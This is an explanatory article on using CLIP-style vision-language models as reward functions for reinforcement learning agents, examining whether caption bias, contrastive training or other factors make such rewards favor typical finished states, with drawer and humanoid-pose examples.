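# CLIP-style rewards and their preference for recognizable end states

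## How does a sentence become a reward?

A CLIP-style reward is a number, computed by comparing a camera image with a sentence, that is used to train a reinforcement learning agent. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts toward behavior that earned more reward. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. For a robot that should kneel or open a drawer, an engineer usually has to write a formula, and good formulas are hard to write. In the early 2020s, researchers began to describe the task in a sentence instead. A vision-language model (VLM), which processes images or video together with text, scores how well the agent's current view fits the sentence, and that score is the reward. The best known of these models is CLIP, which learned from images and text on the web.

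A sentence can work as a reward at least some of the time. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, taught a simulated humanoid to kneel with "a humanoid robot kneeling" as the only description of the task. But a model that learned from web images might recognize a finished scene well and still give the agent little information about whether it is getting closer. A kneeling figure or an open drawer is a familiar sight with a familiar name, unlike most of the half-finished positions on the way there. Whether this problem arises depends in part on how researchers turn the sentence into a number, which they have done in several ways.

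### A drawer, a reward and a return

Opening a drawer is a convenient test case. It is one of the 50 simulated robot-arm manipulation tasks in the *Meta-World* benchmark (2019), and researchers still use it. In *PAWS* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences, the arm has to slide the drawer out along its rail to a set distance. Opening a drawer requires more of the arm than closing one. *Meta-World+* (2025), an updated version of the benchmark, classes closing as a task where the arm has to apply force and opening as one where it has to grasp and manipulate something.

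The state is the full situation at one moment: where the arm, its fingers and the drawer are. An action is one small command, such as moving the gripper slightly or squeezing its fingers. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training consists of changing that rule. Every action leads to a new state and a reward, and one run from the starting position to the time limit is an episode. The agent tries to maximize the return, which adds up the rewards of the whole episode but counts later ones for less:

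$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The experiments in *Meta-World* use γ = 0.99 and episodes of 500 steps. With this γ, a reward of 1 received 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 today, and one received 500 steps from now is worth less than 0.01.

A goal state is one in which the task counts as done. In the benchmark, the drawer task is done when the drawer's distance to its target position is below 0.03. Every state between the start and a goal state is an intermediate state. A sparse reward is given only on success, so here it would be 1 when the drawer is at its target and 0 otherwise. This reward is accurate, but an arm that begins with random movements may never open the drawer, and then the reward is 0 in every episode and the agent has nothing to learn from. A dense reward gives the agent something at every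 step. It might give a little as the gripper nears the handle, more once the fingers close on it, and more again as the drawer slides out.

Meta-World comes with hand-written dense rewards. *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as structured, multi-component rewards that generally range from 0 to 10. They make learning efficient, but they rely on quantities that are available exactly in a simulator and not on a real robot. *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) objects to them for this reason and trains on the benchmark's success signal instead. In *RoboCLIP*, Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of lifting an object, where a useful reward would grow with the object's height above the ground, which is not trivial to obtain without access to the full state. A reward computed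 from a sentence and a camera image would avoid these measurements. If it also rose as the robot made progress on the task, it would serve as a dense reward with almost no engineering effort.

### Scoring one picture

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of two neural networks trained together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture and its own text get similar vectors and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. Unlike a generative VLM, which answers in text, CLIP outputs only vectors, which can then be compared.

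The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Classifying a photograph means computing its similarity to each of several candidate sentences and picking the highest. A reward instead compares one fixed sentence with many pictures. These are frames of a single scene, and two of them may differ only in that a drawer is open a few centimeters further.

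Rocamonde and colleagues call their method VLM-RM, for vision-language model as reward model. Its basic form is the cosine similarity and nothing else:

$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s) = \frac{\text{CLIP}_L(l)\cdot \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))}{\lVert \text{CLIP}_L(l)\rVert \; \lVert \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))\rVert}$$

Here *l* is the sentence, *s* is the state, ψ(*s*) is the camera image of that state, and the subscripts L and I mark the language and image encoders. During training, the program encodes the sentence once and stores what happens as the agent acts. At intervals, the image encoder processes a batch of stored frames, and the program computes each frame's similarity to the sentence and records it as the reward for that step. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent on these rewards.

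The formula scores one frame at a time, so a half-open drawer earns the same reward whether the arm is pulling it out or pushing it back in. The sentences also describe results rather than procedures. For a toy car that has to climb a hill, Rocamonde and colleagues wrote "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag". For the drawer, the natural sentence would be "an open drawer". Rocamonde and colleagues say they focus on goals because these are the most straightforward tasks to specify with an image-text model, and they suggest video encoders as a way to go further. The designer therefore writes some preference for the end state into the reward, even before any bias in CLIP has an effect.

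Suppose that three frames of an episode get these similarities to "an open drawer" (the numbers are invented):

- 0.21 with the drawer shut and the arm in the air,
- 0.22 with the gripper on the handle and the drawer partly out,
- 0.29 with the drawer at its target.

VLM-RM uses exactly these values as rewards. It gives one at every step, which makes the reward dense, but most of that reward carries no information because training can only use the differences between returns. With the settings that Rocamonde and colleagues chose for their humanoid, γ = 0.95 and 100 steps, an arm that never moves would collect a return of about 4.2, and an arm that somehow held the drawer open from the first step would collect about 5.8.

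The constant part of the reward can mislead an experimenter. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart balances a pole, the episode normally ends when the pole falls. If every step gives a positive reward, the agent collects more by keeping the episode going, so it learns to balance the pole even when the reward has nothing to do with poles. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore removed the early ending.

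They also offer a variant, goal-baseline regularization, which needs a second sentence for the neutral scene. In the drawer task this could be "a drawer". Write **g** for the vector of the goal sentence, **b** for that of the baseline sentence and **x** for that of the frame, all scaled to length 1, and let *L* be the line through **b** and **g**. Then

$$R_{\text{reg}}(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}_L\mathbf{x} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{g}\rVert^2$$

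where proj means the nearest point on the line. With α = 0 the formula reduces to the cosine similarity. With α = 1 only the frame's position along the line from "a drawer" to "an open drawer" affects the reward, and everything else in the picture, such as the color of the table, drops out. Intermediate values of α mix the two. The idea is that the direction from baseline to goal captures the change that the task calls for, though Rocamonde and colleagues point out that it may not capture all of it.

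### Scoring a whole episode

A single frame cannot show motion, and RoboCLIP, the method of Sontakke and colleagues, replaces it with a video of the entire episode. The episode lasts 128 steps, and the program saves an image at each. It then thins the 128 images to 32, because the model it uses, S3D, learned from clips of 32 frames, and crops each image around its center. S3D's video encoder turns the 32 frames into one vector, and its text encoder does the same for a sentence such as "robot closing green drawer". The reward is the product of the two vectors, and it arrives only at the last step *T*:

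$$r_T = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}, \qquad r_t = 0 \ \text{ for all } t < T$$

where **u** is the vector of the task description and **v** that of the video. This is a plain dot product, without the division by the lengths of the vectors that makes a cosine, so two videos whose vectors point in the same direction can still earn different amounts. The policy, meanwhile, does not look at the video. It reads the simulator's state, and only the reward depends on pixels.

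Sontakke and colleagues call this reward sparse because it comes once per episode. Every episode receives a score, even one that leaves the drawer where it was, so the reward is not sparse in the stricter sense of being given only for success. The score doesn't indicate when in the episode the agent did well. If the gripper reached the handle at step 60 and then moved away, both events go into one number, and the learning algorithm needs many episodes to determine which of the 128 actions were worth repeating.

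S3D learned from narrated instructional videos rather than captioned photographs. Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019), in *HowTo100M*, assembled its training data from 1.22 million such videos on YouTube. They took some 23,600 physical tasks from the how-to site WikiHow, searched for videos of each, and cut the results into 136 million clips. Each clip is paired with whatever the narrator was saying at that moment, usually transcribed by speech recognition. An average clip lasts four seconds and comes with about four words, not counting words like "the" and "of".

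Narration of this kind follows a process, so it should describe intermediate states better than a photo caption does, but it often doesn't match what is on screen. When Miech, Zhukov and colleagues checked 400 pairs of clips and narration by hand, they could see at least one of the mentioned objects or actions in 51% of them. People talk about a step before or after they show it, or leave it out because the picture makes it clear. In *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos*, Miech, Laptev and colleagues (2019) therefore gave each 3.2-second clip several nearby pieces of speech as possible matches, only some of which have to fit.

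RoboCLIP's text encoder processes up to 16 words separately and keeps the largest value in each position of their vectors, so word order has no effect: "robot closing green drawer" and "green robot closing drawer" get the same vector. An explanation of what these rewards prefer that relies on how people caption photographs applies to VLM-RM but not to RoboCLIP, whose model didn't learn from photo captions.

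### From a score to a yes or no

A similarity of 0.22 is hard to interpret by itself. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, a paper from Google DeepMind, get around this by comparing the goal sentence with alternative sentences for the same frame. They feed the similarities into a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

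$$p = \frac{\exp(c_{\text{goal}}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(c_k/\tau)}$$

where each *c* is the similarity of the frame to one sentence and the sum runs over the goal and all the alternatives. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences count: the lower it is, the closer the best sentence comes to taking all the probability. If *p* exceeds a threshold β, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise it receives 0 and continues until time runs out. The alternatives are other goals that an agent can achieve in the same environment. Baumli and colleagues draw them once and keep them for the whole of training, because a fresh draw at each step would make the reward for the same frame vary at random.

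In the drawer example, suppose the only alternative is "an open window", with a similarity of 0.20 in all three frames, and τ is 0.01. This temperature is realistic for CLIP, since Radford and colleagues capped the factor that multiplies the similarities at 100 during training, and multiplying by 100 is the same as dividing by 0.01. The goal sentence leads the alternative by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.09. Dividing by τ turns these leads into 1, 2 and 9. With only two sentences, the probability of the goal sentence is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the scaled lead.

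| Frame | Similarity to the goal sentence | Similarity to the alternative | Probability of the goal | Reward at β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer shut | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Drawer partly out | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Drawer at target | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.9999 | 1 |

The probabilities still rise from frame to frame, as the raw similarities did, but the threshold discards the difference between the shut and the partly open drawer. With one alternative and this temperature, a threshold of 0.95 means that a frame gets a reward only if its similarity to the goal sentence exceeds its similarity to the alternative by about 0.03.

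The result is sensitive to both the temperature and the threshold. At a temperature of 0.1, the three probabilities would be 0.52, 0.55 and 0.71, and even the open drawer would get no reward. At the original temperature with a threshold of 0.85, the partly open drawer would pass. This false positive reward, given for behavior that does not fulfill the instruction, would end the episode, so the agent would have no reason to pull any further. The choice of alternatives also affects the result. If "a half-open drawer" were on the list and scored 0.28 in the last frame, the probability of the goal would fall to about 0.73 and the agent would get no reward for finishing the task.

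### Two questions, one number

Designers want these scores to show whether the agent has reached the goal and whether it is closer than before. The reward of Baumli and colleagues only detects the goal, so an agent learns nothing until it happens to reach a state that passes the threshold. VLM-RM uses each frame's score for both purposes. RoboCLIP needs to compare closeness between episodes, so a video in which the gripper grasps the handle should score higher than one in which it waves about.

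A score can be very good at detecting the goal and still be useless for measuring how close the agent is to it. Rocamonde and colleagues evaluate a reward model partly by its EPIC distance from a perfect goal detector, which gives 1 in goal states and 0 in all others. EPIC distance measures how much two reward functions differ, and in this setting it depends only on the correlation between the model's scores and the detector's. The three frames above score 0.21, 0.22 and 0.29, and the detector gives them 0, 0 and 1, so the correlation is about 0.993, close to the maximum of 1. If the first two scores were swapped, so that the shut drawer got 0.22 and the partly open one 0.21, the correlation would be the same, but an agent would lose reward when it started to pull the drawer open.

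## Why might training on captioned images favor typical end states?

A CLIP-style reward might favor end states because of the captioned images CLIP learned from. People who post pictures on the web may mostly photograph drawers that are shut or properly open, and caption the open ones "open drawer". A model trained on these pairs might score the finished scene highly and give all the earlier stages similar scores. This caption explanation is plausible, but it is an inference that combines three claims, each of which needs separate evidence: that captions leave out how far a process has got, that photographs over-represent typical and finished scenes, and that CLIP's training objective does not make up for either.

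These claims do not all have the same consequence. If captions lack the words to distinguish partial from finished states, the scores should be flat across those states. For example, if a half-open and a fully open drawer are both captioned "open drawer", training gives no basis for ranking one above the other. If finished scenes are overrepresented in the photographs, the scores should peak at those scenes. Either effect would cause trouble for an agent, but only the peak is a preference for end states.

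### What people leave out of captions

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, compared how often people write about things with how often those things happen, and called the discrepancy reporting bias. Most of their counts come from about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006. "Murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Won the race" appears 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have more losers than winners. Four phrases for taking part, such as "ran in the race", total 22,512. The race is their closest example to the question of end states, because people mention the successful outcome more often than the activity that led to it.

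Gordon and Van Durme trace reporting bias to the way people communicate. Speakers try to be informative and interesting, so they omit what the listener can infer, such as that a man has two legs or a pencil is yellow. This does not always favor end states. Gordon and Van Durme note that people don't say "I paid for the book and then I owned it", where the omitted part is the end result. People also mention unusual things, so someone might caption a photo of a house because it is half-built. Reporting bias should lead people to omit unfinished states only when those states are obvious or trivial.

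Image captions also leave out object states. *Towards Reporting Bias in Visual-Language Datasets* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows two pictures captioned "salmon dish on the table", one of sliced salmon and one of a whole fish. The caption is correct for both, so it doesn't help a model trained on such pairs tell slices from a whole fish. Wu and colleagues give this as an illustration and did not count how often captions omit such differences.

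In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated how often captions express four kinds of information: spatial relations, time, negation and number. They searched LAION-2B, a collection of roughly two billion web images and their texts that was used to train OpenCLIP, the open reproduction of CLIP. For each kind, they searched for a few keywords, then read 100 of the matching texts to estimate how many used the keyword in the relevant sense to describe something visible in the image. The "under" in "jeans under $25", for instance, does not count as a spatial relation. They then tested whether OpenCLIP models gave the correct caption for an image a higher similarity score than the other candidates.

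| Kind of information | Keywords | Estimated share of LAION-2B captions | Accuracy of five OpenCLIP models | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | "on top of", "under", "left of", "right of" | 0.1% | 26–31% | 25% |
| Temporal | "before", "after" | 0.2% | 52–59% | 50% |
| Negation | "not", "n't" | 0.1% | 12–13% | 25% |
| Counting | "two" to "ten", "2" to "10" | 1.7% | 43–64% | 11% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of the captions. The models did best by far at counting, which is also the most frequent of the four. That fits the idea that CLIP learns what captions mention, though four data points are weak evidence, and the counting test drew its images from LAION. Accuracy on negation was below chance because the models ignore "not" and pick the captions that name what is in the picture. Across 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of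 data, Kamath and colleagues found no improvement with scale on the spatial and temporal tests.

Kamath and colleagues did not test stages of a process. They use "temporal" to mean before or after an event, and their test consists of 200 images, each with one caption of either kind. They also did not search for "half-open", "partly" or "almost", so their figures don't show how often captions name an intermediate state. Applying the result to drawers assumes that people treat the stage of a process as they treat its place in time.

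One of their experiments makes this assumption more reasonable. Annotators captioned the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions of COCO, an established caption dataset, 2 of the 100 captions contained temporal information and 2 contained a negation. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, these numbers rose to 44 and 52. Asking only for longer captions did not have this effect, as 50 captions of at least 50 words contained no negation or temporal information. So people can describe such things in a picture but rarely do unless asked, and the same could easily be true of a partly open drawer.

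### What people photograph

Content can be missing from the images themselves, not just from their captions. Kamath and colleagues looked into why annotators mostly counted only to two and found that few of the pictures contained more than two of anything. They concluded that bias in the images needs study as well as bias in the text.

Psychological research on categories gives a reason to expect such a bias. *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning* (Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos, 2021) summarizes work by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues, who found that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. A pigeon, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. By analogy, a prototypical image shows a thing or a pose in its most typical, easily recognized form. If people prefer to publish such images and give them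 short, obvious captions, then CLIP has learned mainly from states that people commonly photograph and name, which could be called captionable states. However, Rosch's research is about how people think of categories and does not measure which images they upload.

A typical scene may also show an unfinished task. Suppose furniture sellers usually pull a drawer out partway to show what is inside. Then the typical image of an open drawer would show it half-open, and the similarity to "an open drawer" could be highest before the robot has finished. This problem does not arise for a kneeling humanoid, since the typical picture of kneeling shows the pose the designer wants. Whether a preference for typical images helps or hurts at the goal would therefore depend on the task.

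ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual camera angles and object positions, provides some indirect evidence on viewpoint. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, report that a small version of OpenAI's CLIP classified 44% of the ObjectNet images correctly, against 63% of the images in the standard ImageNet test. The two sets differ in more than viewpoint, but the gap is consistent with CLIP having been trained mostly on images that show objects from typical angles.

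Filtering the training data may strengthen the preference. LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-2B, consists of 400 million image-text pairs selected because CLIP rated the image and text as similar. An awkward picture of a half-finished job, with a caption that names only the object, might fail this test more often than a clean picture of the result, but this is a conjecture. It also applies only to models trained on data filtered this way, which excludes the original CLIP.

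None of this evidence compares finished with unfinished states. The claim that the web has more pictures of open drawers than of half-open ones, or that open drawers get more exact captions, is a guess from everyday experience. The caption explanation depends most on this guess, because missing words alone would only make the scores similar across states.

Even if the guess is right and pictures of half-open drawers are rare, it still matters how badly CLIP handles rare pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared test images with their nearest counterparts in LAION, measuring similarity with a CLIP model's image vectors. Accuracy rose steadily with similarity. CLIP correctly classified 35% of sketches of everyday objects when the nearest training image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% when the training data contained a near-copy.

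That evidence for the caption explanation looks strong, but it is only a correlation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then tested the explanation by removing images from a training set of about 201 million. They took out the 8.3 million that resembled the test sketches more closely than anything in ImageNet's training set did, and retrained CLIP from scratch. Its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50% to 45%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to reach about 14%. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's ability to recognize sketches, and most of it comes from something else in a large and varied dataset.

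By analogy, CLIP might handle half-open drawers quite well even if it had seen few of them, by combining what it learned from other drawers and other half-open things. The analogy is limited because recognizing a sketched dog as a dog is easier than ordering two pictures of the same drawer by how far open it is, and because the experiments included no images from robot simulators.

### What the training objective leaves alone

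During training, CLIP processes a batch of *N* images together with their *N* captions. Write $c_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, and τ for the temperature. The loss for image *i*, which training tries to make small, is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(c_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(c_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the softmax probability of the image's own caption among all the captions in the batch. When that probability is close to 1, the loss is close to 0. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way, and training reduces the average of the two terms. The loss is contrastive because it depends on how much better an image matches its own caption than the other captions in the batch, and the formula has no term for how well the caption describes the image.

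Take a photograph of a half-open drawer with the caption "an open drawer", and let the other three captions in the batch be about a beach, a wedding and a bus. Suppose that the photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to its own caption and 0.10 to each of the others. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss is

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + 3e^{-(0.28-0.10)/0.01}\right) = \log\left(1 + 3e^{-18}\right) \approx 0.00000005$$

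or about 5 in 100 million. Even a perfect match could not reduce the loss by more than that. Nothing in this batch pushes the vectors of half-open and open drawers apart, because "drawer" is already enough to tell the photograph from a beach, a wedding and a bus.

Real batches are much larger, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues used 33,600 pairs at a time. If all the other captions in such a batch were as unrelated as these three, the loss would still be only about 0.0005. A single related caption has far more effect. Adding "a closed drawer" to the small batch, at a similarity of 0.26, would raise the loss to 0.13, almost three million times its previous value, and training would then push the model to separate open from closed. To separate half-open from fully open in the same way, a batch needs pictures of both kinds with captions that name the difference. Large random batches will sometimes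 include them, but how often depends on what people write in their captions.

Two pictures in a training batch can also share a caption. Suppose a half-open drawer and a fully open drawer are both labeled "an open drawer". Each copy of the caption is supposed to match its own picture better than the other picture, but the two copies have the same vector, so they cannot both do so. The sum of their losses is smallest when the two pictures are equally similar to the caption, so training on this batch would push toward erasing the difference that a reward for opening the drawer depends on.

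Kamath and colleagues observe that the rare captions that mention position or time tend to do so after describing the most striking content of the picture. That content is enough to pick out the right image, so the model can ignore the rest of the caption without a penalty.

Wu and colleagues tried to remove both the omission and the lack of close alternatives. A language model wrote pairs of captions that differed in one attribute of one object, such as a blue boat and a red boat, and an image generator repainted the object to match. The attributes were mainly color, shape and material. They then trained CLIP further on the original pictures together with these new pairs. The resulting model was better at telling a correct caption from a rearranged one than a CLIP trained for as many steps on the original pictures alone. This fits the account of the loss given above, but the procedure changed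 the captions, the images and the batch difficulty all at once, so the result does not show which change mattered.

Models can learn fine distinctions with this loss. For example, OpenCLIP models trained with this kind of loss count much better than chance. How much learning a particular distinction lowers the loss depends on the training data.

### Can CLIP tell one state from another?

If this is right, CLIP should recognize objects well but their states badly, even in real pictures. *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (Newman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 25,735 frames from instructional videos, showing 44 kinds of objects in 96 states, such as whole and sliced apples or solid and melted chocolate. For each frame, a model had to pick the right description from ten. Newman and colleagues scored the object and the state separately, so choosing "whole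 apple" for a sliced apple counted as the right object in the wrong state. In a harder version, they reworded some of the wrong descriptions to be close to the right one, such as "chocolate that is not melted" for a frame of melted chocolate.

| Model | Right object | Right state | Right state, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92% | 61% | 41% |
| OpenCLIP | 91% | 60% | 37% |
| ALIGN | 91% | 62% | 40% |
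| FLAVA | 97% | 63% | 56% |

A model that recognized nearly every object and then guessed its state would get close to half of the answers right, because the 44 objects have 96 states, an average of a little more than two each. CLIP's 61% is only a little higher than that. The 10% expected from choosing randomly among ten descriptions is a misleadingly low baseline.

The drop from 61% to 41% on the harder version may be partly due to CLIP's trouble with language. Kamath and colleagues found that CLIP ignores "not", so it may match an image of melted chocolate with "chocolate that is not melted" even if it recognizes that the chocolate has melted.

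Newman and colleagues looked for an easy fix and did not find one. Cropping the picture to the object barely changed CLIP's accuracy on a hand-checked subset (66% before, 64% after). SigLIP, a stronger model of the same general type, reached 79% on that subset and 57% in the harder version. When they plotted CLIP's text vectors, the vectors clustered by object, with descriptions of different states of the same object close together. The text encoder itself seems to give the state little weight.

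These results come from models from 2024 and earlier, and they concern insensitivity to states in general. Newman and colleagues do not report whether the errors favor finished states, such as whether CLIP labels a whole apple as sliced more often than the reverse. They also chose frames that people could label without seeing the rest of the video, and included only irreversible changes. This excludes opening and closing, and probably most of the ambiguous frames halfway through a change.

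*STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) comes closer to testing intermediate states. It contains 404 pairs of frames from first-person videos, with descriptions such as "a slightly opened door" and "a fully opened door". For each pair, a model had to match both pictures to the right descriptions, match both descriptions to the right pictures, and name the change. GPT-4o, the best of eight models, got all five answers right for 11% of the pairs, compared with 1.6% for guessing, but for only 3% of the pairs that differed slightly. All eight models were generative VLMs current in early 2025, and the study did not include CLIP.

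Most of the models' errors came from giving the same letter, A or B, for both pictures in a pair. Ukai and colleagues instead compared how strongly one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, favored A for each picture, and assigned A to the picture with the stronger preference. This matched both pictures correctly in 74% of the pairs. The model had often encoded the difference between slightly and fully open, even though its answers didn't reflect it. If the same holds for CLIP, poor scores for intermediate states would not prove that its image encoder fails to distinguish them.

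Training on better descriptions gave a small gain. Ukai and colleagues had GPT-4o label sequences of video frames in order, producing 13 million descriptions such as "closed cabinet", "partially open cabinet" and "fully open cabinet". After one round of additional training on these, Qwen2.5-VL got everything right for 7.2% of the pairs, up from 5.5%. The small gain suggests that missing descriptions may not be the whole problem, but lightly adjusting a finished model is a weak test of what it would have learned if trained on such data from the beginning.

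### Other explanations

If the caption explanation is right, CLIP should separate states that people call by different names, even when the pictures are similar, and confuse different-looking states that share a name. This should hold in real photographs as well as in simulated scenes. A direct test would be to count how often captions name each state of an object and check whether CLIP's scores separate the frequently named states better. Several other mechanisms could produce similar rewards without involving captions.

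**Domain shift** is the difference between the images a model learned from and those it has to score. A simulated robot arm over a plain table looks unlike most web photographs, and this may disturb the scores of every frame. If domain shift is the cause, the same half-open drawer should get a sensible score in a photograph, and more realistic textures should help even with the same sentence and robot position. The caption explanation doesn't predict either. Newman and colleagues used real video frames and still found weak recognition of states, so domain shift cannot be the only cause of that weakness, though it could add to it in a simulator. Domain shift alone also doesn't explain why a goal state should score higher than an intermediate one, since the same simulator draws both, but it might when combined with noise. The goal usually looks more different from the start than any frame in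 between, so if the noise hides small differences, the goal may be the only state whose score stands out.

**Weak spatial detail** would also make CLIP favor typical end states, whatever the captions contained. *Stateful Visual Encoders for Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that encoders such as CLIP can struggle to expose fine spatial detail. Moving a drawer a few centimeters changes the image only slightly. If CLIP registers only large changes, the score will stay flat while the drawer slides and then jump once the scene as a whole looks different.

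Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that better data cannot fix this, because the fault lies in cosine similarity itself. They start from what CLIP does well, which is to make a picture of a cat and a dog similar to "cat" and to "dog" and dissimilar to everything else. They show that the best vector for that picture points in the direction of the sum of the cat and dog vectors, which is the same whichever animal stands on the left. By similar reasoning, they conclude that no CLIP-like model can represent basic content correctly and also represent spatial relations, negation, or which attribute belongs to which object. Their argument assumes each vector is at its ideal position, whereas recognizing the cat and the dog only requires the right words to score higher than the wrong ones. A real model can therefore deviate somewhat from the ideal, and a small deviation may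 be enough for a reward to rank two frames.

OpenCLIP did barely better than chance on scenes such as a cup to the left of a plate. A preference for typical end states doesn't explain this failure, because such a scene is finished and easy to photograph. Kamath and colleagues attribute the failure to the rarity of spatial words in captions, while Kang and colleagues attribute it to the geometry of CLIP's embedding space. Training a CLIP model from scratch on captions full of spatial relations would help decide between these explanations, since the model would still fail if the geometric argument is right. Kamath and colleagues found that extra counting examples improved LLaVA-1.5's counting from 50% to 54%, but LLaVA-1.5 is a generative VLM whose answers don't come from a single cosine.

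**The lack of motion in a single frame** would cause a different kind of error, one that appears when the direction of movement matters. However detailed the captions, a half-open drawer gets the same score whether it is opening or closing. If this is the cause, a model given several frames should do better even with the same sparse captions, whereas if captions are the cause, more frames should help only when the accompanying text describes the steps. Missing direction cannot explain why a score would fail to rise as a drawer opens further, because a single image shows how far it is open. Nor can it explain why CLIP often could not label the apples and chocolate in Newman and colleagues' frames, since people could label them from a single picture.

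## Which goals have these rewards taught?

The goals that agents have learned from CLIP-style rewards roughly test the caption explanation. If familiar pictures with familiar names get the highest scores, agents should learn goals that people often photograph and name, and do worse at others. Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid experiment suits this test because it varied the sentence describing the goal while keeping the body and the learning algorithm the same.

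### Eight poses

The humanoid is a standard body in the physics simulator MuJoCo. It comes with a reward for standing, based on the height of its center of mass, but with none for kneeling or doing the splits. Rocamonde and colleagues wrote one sentence for each of eight poses and kept the first wording they tried. The reward was the plain cosine similarity from ViT-bigG-14, the largest CLIP model then available to the public. Each agent trained for 10 million steps. Every sentence began with "a humanoid robot" and continued as follows:

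| Rest of the sentence | What the rater looked for | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "kneeling" | Both knees on the floor, in balance | 100% |
| "seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | Seated, knees on the floor and turned out, feet turned in | 100% |
| "standing up" | Upright without falling | 100% |
| "standing up, with both arms raised" | Standing, both arms up | 100% |
| "practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | On the floor, legs stretched out | 100% |
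| "standing up with hands on hips" | Both hands on the hips, not on the chest | 64% |
| "standing up, with its arms crossed" | Arms crossed, not just hands touching | 0% |
| "standing up on one leg" | Only one leg on the floor, in balance | 0% |

For each pose, Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid four times, changing only the random seed, and kept the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. One of them then watched 100 episodes of that policy, each 100 steps long, and counted an episode as a success if they estimated that the humanoid was in the pose for at least half of the steps. The success rates therefore measure how reliably the selected policy performs, and a pose could score 100% even if three of the four runs failed.

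On their project page, Rocamonde and colleagues warn that numbers based on human labels might mislead, and provide videos of the agents as a check. A rater could hardly be lenient enough to give a failed pose 100%. The 64% for hands on hips is less certain because it depends on borderline judgments, such as whether a hand is on the hip or slightly above it.

The humanoid starts each episode upright, according to Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024) in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, so an agent rewarded for "standing up" begins at its goal and only has to avoid falling. Its success therefore doesn't show that the reward can guide an agent toward a goal. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a summary of the same experiment, reports that the humanoid could briefly stand on one leg or cross its arms but not do either competently,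 so a success rate of 0% in the table doesn't mean that the agent never reached the pose.

### Familiar poses that failed

Crossed arms and hands on hips are everyday poses with short names. They are probably at least as common in web photographs and captions as the side splits, though there seems to be no count. The agent failed at one and managed the other only part of the time, which suggests that a familiar name is not enough to make a pose easy to learn. More work on the sentences and the training settings brought no major improvement.

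Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that these two poses look too much like plain standing for CLIP to distinguish them. The successful poses fit this idea, since kneeling, the lotus position and the splits all bring the body down to the floor, and raised arms change its outline. Crossed arms lie in front of the chest and barely change the outline. When the goal is crossed arms, an agent may get almost as much reward for just standing, so it has little incentive to learn the pose.

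The wording may add to the problem. All three sentences with a success rate below 100% contain "standing up", which is true of the humanoid from the first step. But the sentence for raised arms also contains it, and that agent succeeded, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

The humanoid probably failed to stand on one leg for a different reason. Its legs end in round stumps, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that balancing on one of them is very hard or impossible in the simulator. Cachet and colleagues gave their humanoid proper feet because they wanted it to balance in many poses. This failure is therefore weak evidence about CLIP. A physical limit doesn't explain the failure with crossed arms, since the agent did cross them briefly, although holding the pose may be harder than reaching it.

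A direct test would be to place the humanoid in the crossed-arms pose by hand and check whether it scores clearly higher than plain standing. Cachet and colleagues did something close to this for 256 descriptions, including folded arms, hands on hips and balancing on one leg. Their method first searches millions of body positions for one that scores highly with a large CLIP-type model, and a separately trained policy then moves the humanoid there. This distinguishes a score that picks the wrong pose from a policy that can't reach the right one. However, they measured success mainly with the models' own scores, so their results don't show how many of the 256 poses a person would accept.

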